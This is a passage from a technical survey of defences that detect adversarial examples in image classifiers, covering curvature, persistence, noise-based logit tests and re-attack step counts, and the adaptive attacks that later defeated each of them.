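1. Draw T random vectors v of length 1.
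2. For each class i other than the predicted one, calculate vᵀGᵢv for every vector, where Gᵢ = P Hᵢ P / ‖∇Fᵢ‖. The matrix P removes the part of v that points along the gradient.
3. Average the results over all vectors and classes to get the statistic ρ.
4. If ρ is at least a threshold t, flag the input. The class whose boundary has the highest positive curvature is the estimate of the original label.

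The second derivatives should be computed at the nearest boundary point, but finding that point takes time, so the detector computes them at the input, assuming the boundary is close.

The detector needed no training on adversarial examples. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on three ImageNet networks with DeepFool examples, which stop very near the boundary. With the best threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. With t = 0, it recovered the correct label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

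### What a margin does to the curvature test

The detector is meant for very small perturbations. When Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the DeepFool perturbations on GoogLeNet by 2 and by 5, detection became less accurate with each increase. They proposed using the detector alongside others, which tend to do better on larger perturbations. As with Cao and Gong's reliance on MagNet, an attacker could look for a perturbation size that none of the combined detectors handles well.

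In these tests, only the examples with scaled perturbations had a substantial margin. Doubling a minimal perturbation moves the image about as far past a flat boundary as the original image was in front of it. OPTMARGIN's average distortion on ImageNet was 1.9 times OPTBRITTLE's, so the doubled perturbations are fairly close to OPTMARGIN's in relative size. They may match poorly in direction, because OPTMARGIN does not simply stretch a minimal perturbation.

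In principle, a margin need not defeat a curvature test. If an example moves straight back from its nearest boundary point, an exact test would still measure the same positive curvature at that point until some other part of the boundary became closer. The practical detector takes its derivatives at the input, though, so its estimate of the boundary's curvature should get worse as the margin grows. This would explain the loss of accuracy on the scaled perturbations.

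Attackers also seem to have room to move further into the region with the wrong label. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether adversarial images sit in isolated pockets. They took 1,000 pairs, each made up of a natural image and an adversarial image that CaffeNet gave the same label. For every pair, they found a path between the two images along which the label stayed the same at all the closely spaced points they checked. The paths were on average only 0.01% longer than a straight line. Checking points doesn't prove that the whole path stayed in the region, but the result makes small isolated pockets an unlikely explanation for most adversarial examples.

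An attacker who knows about the detector could also add ρ to the attack's loss function to search for examples with low or negative curvature. All the perturbed images in the detection tests came from DeepFool, which does not do this.

### Persistence: how much noise a label withstands

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measure how stable the label is near an input without using derivatives. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and count how many noisy copies keep the input's label. A point is (γ, σ)-stable if the probability of keeping the label is at least γ. Its γ-persistence is the largest σ for which the point is stable at every smaller noise level. They usually set γ = 0.7.

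Unlike the margin, persistence ignores rare errors, such as a nearby adversarial example that random noise almost never reaches. The two are proportional near a flat boundary. Since Φ(0.524) = 0.7, the 0.7-persistence there is the margin divided by 0.524, or about 1.9 times the margin.

To estimate persistence, Bell and colleagues start with one noise level at which the point is stable and another at which it is not, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. This gives the right answer if the share of unchanged labels falls steadily as the noise grows. If the share dips and recovers, the search can return too high a value.

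They measured 300 natural and 300 adversarial MNIST digits on each of 14 networks. The adversarial ones came from L-BFGS, an early attack that uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for a small change. The table gives averages for eight of the networks, with distortion measured as an RMS distance.

| Network | Test accuracy | Distortion | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
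| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, medium regularisation | 90.8% | 0.178 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.3% | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
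| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

On all nine convolutional networks, natural digits were at least five times as persistent as adversarial ones. The difference was small on the networks with two hidden layers, and on the one-layer networks the adversarial digits were more persistent.

For ImageNet, Bell and colleagues used photographs of goldfinches and attacks aimed at 28 other classes. On AlexNet, average persistence was 0.0155 for natural images and 0.0049 for adversarial ones, a ratio of about 3. On VGG-16, the averages were 0.0146 and 0.0011, a ratio of about 13. The ratios are easier to interpret than the values. In a separate test on a goldfinch, they tried noise levels up to 2, so these much smaller averages are probably on a different scale.

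### Crossing from a natural image to an adversarial one

Bell and colleagues also followed the straight line from one goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting", another small bird. Persistence dropped sharply almost exactly where the label changed. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be the same at equal distances on either side of it, so they conclude that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class. This agrees with the asymmetry that Fawzi and colleagues measured from second derivatives.

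However, noise does not always restore the original label. Around the adversarial goldfinch, "goldfinch" became the most common label again only for a short range of noise levels, before other classes became more common. Around two other adversarial images, the original label never became the most common. Bell and colleagues found that noise often favours a third class. A vote on such an example would reject the attacker's label but still return a wrong one, as probably happened with many of Cao and Gong's MNIST images.

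To explain the drop in persistence, they measured the angle at which such lines cross the boundary. They found the crossing point, drew 5,000 random points extremely close to it, and used an attack to move each one across the boundary. They used the new crossings, which covered a small patch of the boundary, to calculate the direction perpendicular to it. They did this for lines between two test images and for lines from a test image to an adversarial one. Both kinds tended to cross obliquely, but the adversarial lines were closer to perpendicular.

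Bell and colleagues suggest that oblique boundaries may be related to adversarial vulnerability. The angles are weak evidence for this, because any attack that finds a fairly short path to the boundary will tend to cross it more directly than a line between two unrelated images. A defender also could not use the angle, or the drop along the line, to judge a suspicious input, because both measurements also require the original image.

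### What a margin does to persistence

None of these attacks was designed to keep a margin, but on the one-layer networks we can check whether they kept one anyway. A one-layer network should have flat boundaries between classes. If so, a persistence of 12.22 on the most strongly regularised one implies a margin of at least 6.4. The average L2 distortion was 7.8, so the attack could have stopped at a distortion of about 1.4 and still fooled the network.

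Bell and colleagues attribute the high persistence to the large distortion that a successful attack needs on such networks. The calculation suggests instead that the attack distorted the inputs much more than necessary. Either way, the examples had a large margin, and a detector that flagged inputs with low persistence would have been more likely to flag natural digits than these examples.

The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. On VGG-16, an attack that builds up momentum over its gradient steps used 31% more distortion than PGD, and its examples were 50% more persistent. On AlexNet, it used 28% more distortion, but its examples were only 6% more persistent.

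An attacker can also aim directly for high persistence. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 moves a copy about as far as OPTMARGIN's own shifts do. If the shifted copies of an OPTMARGIN example share one wrong label, and the example does not depend too closely on those particular shifts, its persistence should be around 0.3 or higher. On the nine convolutional networks, average persistence was below 0.1 for adversarial examples and at least 0.35 for natural ones. The comparison is rough because He and colleagues used a different network. An attacker could raise persistence further by using longer shifts and accepting more distortion.

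Bell and colleagues suggest that persistence might help to make a detector, though they did not build one, and they warn that adaptive attacks might defeat such a detector.

### Estimating the size of a boundary

Second derivatives are awkward for measuring the curvature of the decision boundary in many modern networks. If a network uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The curvature formula gives zero on each flat piece, however sharply the boundary turns at the creases, so a useful measurement has to be taken over some distance.

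Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, start from the volume of the layer of points within a small distance ε of the boundary. For a smooth boundary of area A, a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives this volume as

V(ε) = 2ε · ( A + k₂ε²/3 + … )

where k₂ depends on the curvature. When ε is small, the volume is almost proportional to the area. If it grows faster than ε does, the boundary is probably curved. Burfitt and colleagues observed such growth around MNIST training images, and the effect weakened as they increased dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the layer covers both sides of the boundary, so bends in opposite directions count equally. The method therefore cannot reveal the asymmetry that Fawzi and colleagues used for detection.

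To estimate the volume, they draw 100,000 random points from a chosen region and try an FGSM step of size ε from each. The share of points whose label changes is an estimate of the share of the region within ε of the boundary. This estimate tends to be too low because FGSM misses some nearby boundaries. The sampling error depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions.

They applied this to the whole space of possible images, to small cubes around training images, and to cubes around boundary points between images of different classes. For convolutional networks, the volume near training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The pattern was less consistent for fully connected networks.

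These are averages over large regions, and Burfitt and colleagues did not use them to separate natural inputs from adversarial ones. A defender could apply the same sampling to a cube around a single input, but an attacker could then reduce the share of points near the boundary by adding a margin, as with the majority vote. Searching for the boundary with FGSM could make the attacker's task easier. In networks trained well past their best test performance, Burfitt and colleagues found that gradients far from the boundary were often so small that the computer returned zero, which leaves FGSM with no direction to search in.

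## The Odds are Odd: testing how class scores move under noise

A majority vote and a persistence measurement both use only the labels of the noisy copies. The class scores contain more information, because noise can raise the correct class's score without making it the highest. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) built a detector on this effect and reported that it caught 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with about 1% false positives. Within a year, two groups had reduced its detection rate to almost zero.

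### The test statistic

Suppose the network labels an input x as class y. For every other class z, the test starts from the logit difference

D(x) = Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y

This is negative, because y has the highest logit. It is also the logarithm of the odds of z against y, which explains the paper's title. The test has four steps:

1. Add random noise η to x many times and average D over the noisy copies.
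2. Subtract D(x). A positive result means that z has gained on y.
3. Standardise the result, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same change for benign training images of class y.
4. Flag the input if the standardised change for any class z reaches a threshold τ.

In symbols, the standardised change is

g(x) = ( E[D(x + η)] − D(x) − μ ) / σ

Each pair of classes has its own μ, σ and τ, since the network confuses some pairs more easily than others. If the test flags an input, it estimates the correct label as the class whose standardised change exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues got better corrections from a logistic regression classifier trained on the standardised changes of PGD examples.

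As an illustration with invented numbers, take a picture that the network labels "horse":

| | Horse | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without noise | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Average logit with noise | 9 | 8 | 2 |

Noise moves deer from 5 behind horse to 1 behind, a change of +4, and dog from 10 behind to 7 behind, a change of +3. Suppose the same noise on benign horse pictures brings deer closer by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and dog closer by 2, with a standard deviation of 2. The standardised changes are then 3 for deer and 0.5 for dog. With a threshold of 2 for both, the test flags the picture and relabels it "deer". Horse still has the highest average logit, so a majority vote would probably have kept the wrong label.

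Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, made 256 noisy copies for each setting, and took a majority vote among the settings. A single well-chosen setting did nearly as well in about a tenth of the time.

### Why the scores move

If a logit difference were linear in the pixel values, noise with mean zero would have no effect on its average, because the gains and losses would cancel. The test therefore works only where the scores bend. For weak Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, a Taylor expansion puts the average change in D at about

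(s²/2) × (the sum of the second derivatives of D, one for each pixel value)

The test is therefore related to the curvature detector that Fawzi and colleagues proposed, but the defender doesn't have to calculate any derivatives.

Measurements by Roth and colleagues suggest that the wrong class's lead peaks narrowly at the adversarial example. They averaged the natural class's probability over planes that contained the adversarial direction and a random one. The adversarial examples sat inside a cone-shaped region with the natural class on either side. Adding noise to an adversarial example moves it sideways, to points where the wrong class leads by less.

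These adversarial examples were, on average, farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images were. DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.37 to push an adversarial example across the nearest boundary, compared with 0.27 for a natural image. A detector that looked for short distances to the boundary would therefore have missed them. At low to moderate noise levels, the natural class's probability rose faster than any other alternative's, but noise alone did not generally restore the natural class.

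### The reported results

The standard attack in these experiments was PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On five ImageNet networks, the test detected between 99.6% and 99.9% of the adversarial examples, with false positive rates from 0.3% to 1.9%. Its best result on CIFAR-10 was on a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, where it detected 99.1% of attacks and flagged 0.2% of benign images. After correction, the network labelled 92.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 2.6% without the defence.

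Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification implies that, if these CIFAR-10 figures were right, there would be a classifier with about 95% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier he knew of reached about 79% at that radius, which was a reason to suspect that a better attack existed.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise and runs PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the input, a form of expectation over transformation. They allowed a higher false positive rate, up to 5%, for this test.

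| CIFAR-10 network | Benign flagged | PGD detected | Benign flagged, looser setting | Noise-averaged PGD detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| 7-layer | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| 4-layer | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

The drop from 99.1% to 71.4% understates the damage, because the second figure comes with about twenty times as many false alarms. Roth and colleagues still wrote that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector", although more than a quarter of the examples on the Wide ResNet evaded it.

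With correction, the Wide ResNet had 56.0% accuracy on these examples, only slightly more than the 55.2% that an adversarially trained version of the same network had against ordinary PGD. The test also kept more accuracy on benign images (91.7% compared with 87.3%). Its lead on attacked images was larger on the two smaller networks, at 56.6% compared with 44.4% for the 7-layer one and 56.5% compared with 40.4% for the 4-layer one.

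"The Odds are Odd" also tried an attack that followed gradients through the statistical test itself, and found it less effective than averaging over noise. The paper treated the noise-averaged attack as the strongest, but later attacks showed that it barely changed one of the two quantities the test measures.

### Why a very confident example looks abnormal

Tramèr and colleagues found the gap by rewriting the statistic. Call the difference between the logits of y and z the lead of y. Before standardisation, the change that the test measures is

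(lead without noise) − (average lead with noise)

An input can score highly because noise leaves its lead small or negative, or because its lead was unusually large to begin with. The invented numbers below show both cases, assuming the test flags any change above 4.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Minimal Carlini-Wagner example | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
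| PGD example | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| PGD example averaged over noise | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Example with typical scores | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Noise easily changes the label of a minimal Carlini-Wagner example. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score until its steps run out, which gives that class a much larger lead than the top class has on a benign image. That lead can still shrink a lot under noise, even if the noisy copies keep the wrong label by a wide margin. Averaging PGD over noise makes the noisy copies more likely to keep the wrong label, but its loss doesn't prevent the lead without noise from growing too.

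The attacker therefore needs an example that is about as stable as a benign image and classified with about the same confidence, not one with the largest possible margin. In logistic regression, an example's lead is proportional to its distance from the boundary, so an example with typical confidence also has typical stability. In a deep network, an example can have typical confidence without typical stability, so the attacker has to control both.

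*Are Odds Really Odd?*, by Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, provides strong evidence for this explanation. They tested the detector on a ResNet-56 network with CIFAR-10, using pixel values from −1 to 1 and Gaussian noise of four strengths. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the statistical test caught at a 5% false positive rate. The first attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 50, so the network misclassified its examples with very high confidence. The second added noise to the inputs while computing the same loss, and the third is the paper's own attack.

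| Standard deviation of noise | High-confidence attack | With noisy inputs | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, which sends about 92% of pixel values beyond the valid range. Clipping then sets them to −1 or 1 almost regardless of the original picture. Noisy copies of a deer and a truck must therefore be nearly the same as inputs to the network, so their average logits contain very little information about the original input. That leaves the test with only the input's original scores to measure. It still caught 98.6% of the high-confidence examples, so those scores alone were enough to detect them.

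### Matching the scores of a benign image

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the Wide ResNet with the code that Roth and colleagues had released, under the same L∞ limit of 8/255. For an image x, they picked a benign image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²

This loss is zero when the adversarial example has exactly the same logits as the benign image. The model then gives the adversarial example the wrong label, and the target class leads by a normal amount because a real image has the same lead. Raising the target class's score any further would increase the loss.

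The attack fooled the classifier every time. The test detected 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources, which require thousands of runs of the network per image. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the defender having to relax the thresholds to keep the same false positive rate when running more tests.

Some of these examples were still less stable than a benign image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching loss over noisy copies as well:

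E[ ‖Z(x′ + η) − Z(x_t)‖² ]

Detection fell to 0% and the classifier still mislabelled every example, so defended accuracy on attacked images was also zero. Roth and colleagues had averaged over noise too, but with a loss that rewards confidence. The choice of loss explains most of the drop in detection from 71.4% to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work less well on an adversarially trained network, where earlier work found it hard to give an image the logits of another class. They did not try the statistical test on such a network, so it may still help one that is already robust.

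### Mimicking the average benign image

Hosseini and colleagues had reached a very similar attack independently. Instead of copying one image, they copied the average behaviour of a class. For each class t, they took the benign validation images that the network labelled t and calculated two averages: the logits without noise, h_t, and the logits with noise, h′_t. Their logit mimicry attack minimises

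0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖

The first term gives the example a typical lead without noise, and the second gives it one with noise. The attack used 50 PGD steps, again with a limit of 8/255. It fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, and the test caught at most 2.2% of its examples while flagging 5% of benign images.

Both attacks ended with a detection rate below the false positive rate, so the adversarial examples looked more normal than benign images. This makes sense because real images vary around the average for their class, while the attacks aim for that average. In principle, a defender could look for inputs that are unusually close to the average for their class.

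Hosseini and colleagues tried something close to this by training small neural networks to recognise adversarial examples from their logits with and without noise. A detector trained on the κ = 50 examples did better than the statistical test, especially at the lowest noise level, where it caught 99.4% of them compared with the test's 55.4%, but it caught no more than 1.6% of the mimicry examples. Training on mimicry examples raised that to 62.7%, so the mimicry attack had left detectable traces.

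The attack on the classifier and detector together undid that gain. After 25 rounds of retraining on fresh attacks, the detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those designed to evade it. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments are too narrow to establish this, since they cover one network, one dataset and one small detector design, but they do show that an informed attacker could easily undo each improvement in detection.

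### An attacker who cannot see the network

Both breaks assume that the attacker has the network's weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested the defence against an attacker without them. This attacker trains a substitute network on the labels that the defended system gives to the training images, then attacks the substitute. The attacker discards any image that the defence flags, so a working detector also reduces the substitute's training data.

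The statistical test did better here than most of the nine defences in the study. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had the whole training set and used an iterative attack with momentum. The undefended network correctly labelled 25.9% of the resulting examples. With the test in place, the attack failed on 57.8%, because either the label was correct or the test flagged the image.

However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.8% to about 71%. If every mistake is equally bad, the defence is worth using only when more than about 40% of inputs are attacks of this kind. On Fashion-MNIST, it stopped only 2.4 percentage points more of the attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 18 points.

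Those losses of benign accuracy are far higher than the roughly 1% false positive rate that Roth and colleagues reported. This may be partly because Mahmood and colleagues calibrated the test on much weaker PGD examples, with perturbations limited to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, about a sixth of the original 8/255. Such examples should be harder to separate from benign images, so catching them requires stricter thresholds. The study is therefore better evidence that the test can hinder an attacker without access to the network than of how much benign accuracy the defender must give up.

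### Adaptive testing in 2026

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reports the standard tests of several detectors and an adaptive attack on the most successful one. The attack changes a correctly classified picture by at least a set L2 distance, with no upper limit, while keeping the network's original label. The result can look like coloured noise to a person, but the network still gives the correct class with a confidence of almost 1. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 16, a second, independently trained network correctly classified only 48.5% of the altered pictures.

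Borji tested two detectors based on the class scores and one based on features, the values that a network computes before the logits. The feature detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of normal images, relative to how much the features usually vary. Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images that weren't used to fit the detector, because reusing the fitting images would make the false positive rate look too low.

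The two score-based detectors flagged none of the altered pictures because they detect low confidence, and the attack produces high confidence. In the odds test, by contrast, a very large lead could itself cause a picture to be flagged. The feature detector flagged 100% of the pictures, but an attacker who adapted to it evaded it and kept the network's label just as often as before.

Without that last test, the feature detector would have appeared to solve the problem. But the result is for large perturbations, which give the attacker much more room to adjust the features than a limit of 8/255 does. The result therefore does not establish how well a feature-distance detector would withstand adaptive attacks that make small changes.

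## Testing noise robustness and ease of re-attack together

A margin defeats a majority vote and weakens most of the other noise tests. Yu, Hu and colleagues therefore treated a large margin as suspicious in itself in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019). Their detector flags an input if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if a new attack on it takes too many steps to change its label. They argued that an attacker who gets better at passing one test will get worse at passing the other.

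### Why natural images pass both tests

Random noise seldom changes the label of a natural image because it rarely points towards the nearest boundary, but a gradient attack can change the label in a few steps. Yu and colleagues expected that an altered image would usually lack either this robustness to noise or this ease of attack. Noise changes the label of a minimal adversarial example, while an example deep inside the wrong class is hard to attack.

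The detector takes three measurements, using the vector h(x) of class probabilities that the network gives an input x:

1. **Noise:** add Gaussian noise η to the input and calculate Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.
2. **Steps to a chosen class:** run a targeted PGD attack from x and count the steps until the network gives x the target label.
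3. **Steps to any other class:** run an untargeted PGD attack and count the steps until the label changes.

The defence rejects the input if any of the three values is above its threshold. The noise added to each pixel value, on a 0-to-1 scale, has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the targeted attack runs for up to 200 steps and the untargeted one for up to 1,000.

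### How withstanding noise adds steps

Yu and colleagues first considered an attacker who knows only about the noise test. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-101, using a loss with two terms. The first term pulls the adversarial example's class probabilities towards those of the natural image, with the correct class and the target class swapped. If the network gives the natural image a probability of 0.90 for "deer" and 0.05 for "horse", this term pulls the adversarial example towards 0.90 for "horse" and 0.05 for "deer". As with the odds test, aiming for complete certainty would make the adversarial example easier to detect. The second term is the average value of Δ, which the attacker tries to reduce.

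After about 100 optimisation steps, the adversarial examples' values of Δ began to overlap with those of natural images, so the noise test stopped working. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class began to rise above the natural level. By step 400, the middle 40% of adversarial examples hardly overlapped with the middle 40% of natural images on that measure.

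The geometry from earlier sections suggests why. If the boundary were flat, a margin of 0.23 would keep 99% of the noisy copies on the same side. A natural ImageNet image is about that far from its nearest boundary, judging by OPTBRITTLE's average L2 distortion of 0.27 on a different network. With a flat boundary, an adversarial example could therefore pass both tests as easily as a natural image does.

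But the boundary tends to curve around the wrong class's region. The noise here has a length of about 39, assuming the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels. With the radius of 680 estimated earlier from OPTMARGIN's ImageNet results, the example would need a margin of about 1.3, five times the natural image's. This very rough estimate suggests that passing one test does make the other harder to pass.

### An attack on all three measurements

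The authors then designed an attack on the whole detector. A count of steps has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a question that does: would a single step be enough? Write ℓ(x, y) for the cross-entropy loss of the network on input x for class y, which is low when the network gives y a high probability. For a target class t, the attack minimises

λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ and L₂ are the two terms of the earlier attack. The new terms are

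L₃ = average over random classes y′ ≠ t of ℓ( x′ − α∇ℓ(x′, y′), y′ )

L₄ = −ℓ( x′ + α∇ℓ(x′, t), t )

L₃ is low when one gradient step of size α towards a random class reaches that class, and L₄ is low when one step away from the target class leaves it. The authors set the weight λ to 2 for ImageNet and 3 for CIFAR-10 so that the attack still fools the classifier nearly every time. They calculated the gradients of L₃ and L₄ using BPDA, the smooth approximation that Sharad and colleagues also used against region-based classification.

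They ran two versions of this attack, one with the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually uses and one with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares logits. Both could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 out of 255. This is three times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and the changes are often visible.

### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the share of adversarial examples caught at a 20% false positive rate. The learning rate sets how far the attack moves at each step.

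| Attack | Learning rate | Noise test | Steps to chosen class | Steps to any class | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
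| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

An attacker would choose the most successful setting, so the relevant figure is the lowest in the last column, 49.0%. At a 10% false positive rate, the worst case fell to 26.4%. Flagging inputs at random would catch 20% and 10% respectively, so the detector still did much better than chance. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that compares the network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it, caught at most 0.3% of the examples designed to evade it.

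A single test is sometimes better than the combination, because each threshold has to be looser when three tests share one false positive rate. The table also shows the trade-off that Yu and colleagues predicted. The attack often failed the noise test at a low learning rate, while at a high one it passed but usually needed too many steps to reach a chosen class.

Attackers who did not know about the detector did much worse. When they could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, the detector caught 97.6% of the cross-entropy examples and 98.1% of the Carlini-Wagner ones, at a 5% false positive rate. Raising the limit to 0.1 reduced these figures to 89.6% and 57.0%, so allowing larger changes helped even attackers who were not trying to evade detection.

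### CIFAR-10 and running time

On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 37.4% at a 20% false positive rate and 18.7% at 10%. The table again uses a 20% false positive rate, and it omits the untargeted step count because that test detected none of the examples in any setting.

| Attack | Learning rate | Noise test | Steps to chosen class | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.001 | 100% | 2.4% | 99.8% |
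| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 99.1% | 5.0% | 98.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 79.2% | 34.6% | 66.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.001 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 37.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 3.3% | 78.6% | 48.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 1.2% | 97.1% | 74.0% |

Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on CIFAR-10, because neither of its assumptions holds well there. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, which they attribute to less varied training data. They also argue that natural images are comparatively further from the boundary in a space with fewer dimensions. The untargeted step count fails because the network classifies clean images with such high confidence that an untargeted attack on them takes an excessive number of steps, so the threshold has to be very high.

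The detector is also slow. Testing a natural ImageNet image took about 5 seconds. The noise test took less than 0.1 seconds of that, and the untargeted attack took nearly all the rest. The authors name this slowness and the high false positive rate as the method's main limitations, and they do not claim that it can withstand every white-box attack.

### How the defence was defeated

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four terms of the attack's loss at once. Only the first term had an adjustable weight, so they suspected that the other three would hardly affect the result. They also thought it odd that attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss evaded the detector 32% of the time and those using cross-entropy only 8.5%, since the two losses usually give similar results.

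There is an explanation in the code. PGD with an L∞ limit normally uses only the sign of each gradient component, so each step has a fixed size. Yu and colleagues' implementation used the raw gradient of the cross-entropy loss, whose size can range from about 1 to 0.00001 or less, depending on how confident the network is.

This explains only part of the evidence. The 8.5% and 32% match the grey-box results, and on ImageNet the cross-entropy version was the more successful of the two white-box attacks. Yu and colleagues also report using Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient component by its recent size. This rescaling should reduce the problem for the attacker.

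The missing sign matters more inside the detector, which uses the number of steps its own attack takes to estimate distance from the boundary. For an untargeted attack, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the current class. Other things being equal, the starting gradient is therefore about ten thousand times smaller for an image classified with 99.999% confidence than for one classified with 90% confidence. The first image may need far more steps even if it is no further from the boundary.

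The running times suggest this happened. The untargeted count took 4.5 seconds on natural ImageNet images but only 0.14 seconds on cross-entropy adversarial examples, so the natural images looked harder to attack. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the standard version of PGD, though they did not test this.

To defeat the detector, they dropped all four terms and did not write a new combined loss. Their attack has two stages:

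1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD, with the sign, to get an example x′ that the network misclassifies with high confidence. This stage ignores the detector.
2. Search the straight line between x′ and the original image x for a point that passes the detector's tests.

Points on the line have the form

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the example is deep inside the wrong class, so it withstands noise but is too hard to attack. Reducing α moves it back towards the boundary. The distortion shrinks in proportion to α, so every point on the line stays within the original limit.

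Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 evenly spread values of α. This took several minutes per image, because every check runs the detector's own attacks, and it sometimes missed a solution that a finer search found. They then switched to a binary search. If a point withstands noise but is too hard to attack, the search moves towards the original image. If the point is easy to attack but doesn't withstand noise, the search moves back towards x′. If it fails both tests, the attack starts again with a new x′. (The paper's printed update rules reverse the first two moves, which must be a slip, since its explanation gives them correctly.)

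The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the examples. These results use the original threat model, in which the main white-box tests allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value.

### Real conflict or poor optimisation

Natural images pass both tests, and the line search found adversarial examples that pass both for nearly every image, so the claim that the tests are "mutually exclusive" is false. There is still a trade-off, since moving an example deeper into the wrong class makes it more robust to noise but increases the number of steps needed to re-attack it. However, the detector works only if adversarial examples cannot pass both tests at any depth.

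The original results already showed signs of a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, the noise test alone caught 100% of cross-entropy examples at the lowest learning rate, although Yu and colleagues had shown on ImageNet that an attacker can easily pass it. The same test caught only 1.2% of Carlini-Wagner examples at the highest learning rate. The cross-entropy attack had evidently failed the noise test, the easier of the two, so its 99.8% detection rate is very weak evidence that the tests conflict.

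The authors also ran the attack without L₃ and L₄, the terms meant to defeat the step counts. At a 10% false positive rate on ImageNet, the worst-case detection rate rose only from 26.4% to 30.4%. This small rise suggests that the two terms added little to the attack, although the authors took it as a sign that their full attack might be the best possible one based on gradients. In a plot of the four terms during the attack, L₃ stayed high, which the authors attributed to an inherent conflict with L₁ and L₂.

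L₃ is also stricter than the detector. It measures only how close a single step brings the example to each random class, while the detector accepts any number of steps up to its threshold. An attack can therefore keep reducing L₃ when the example would already pass the detector.

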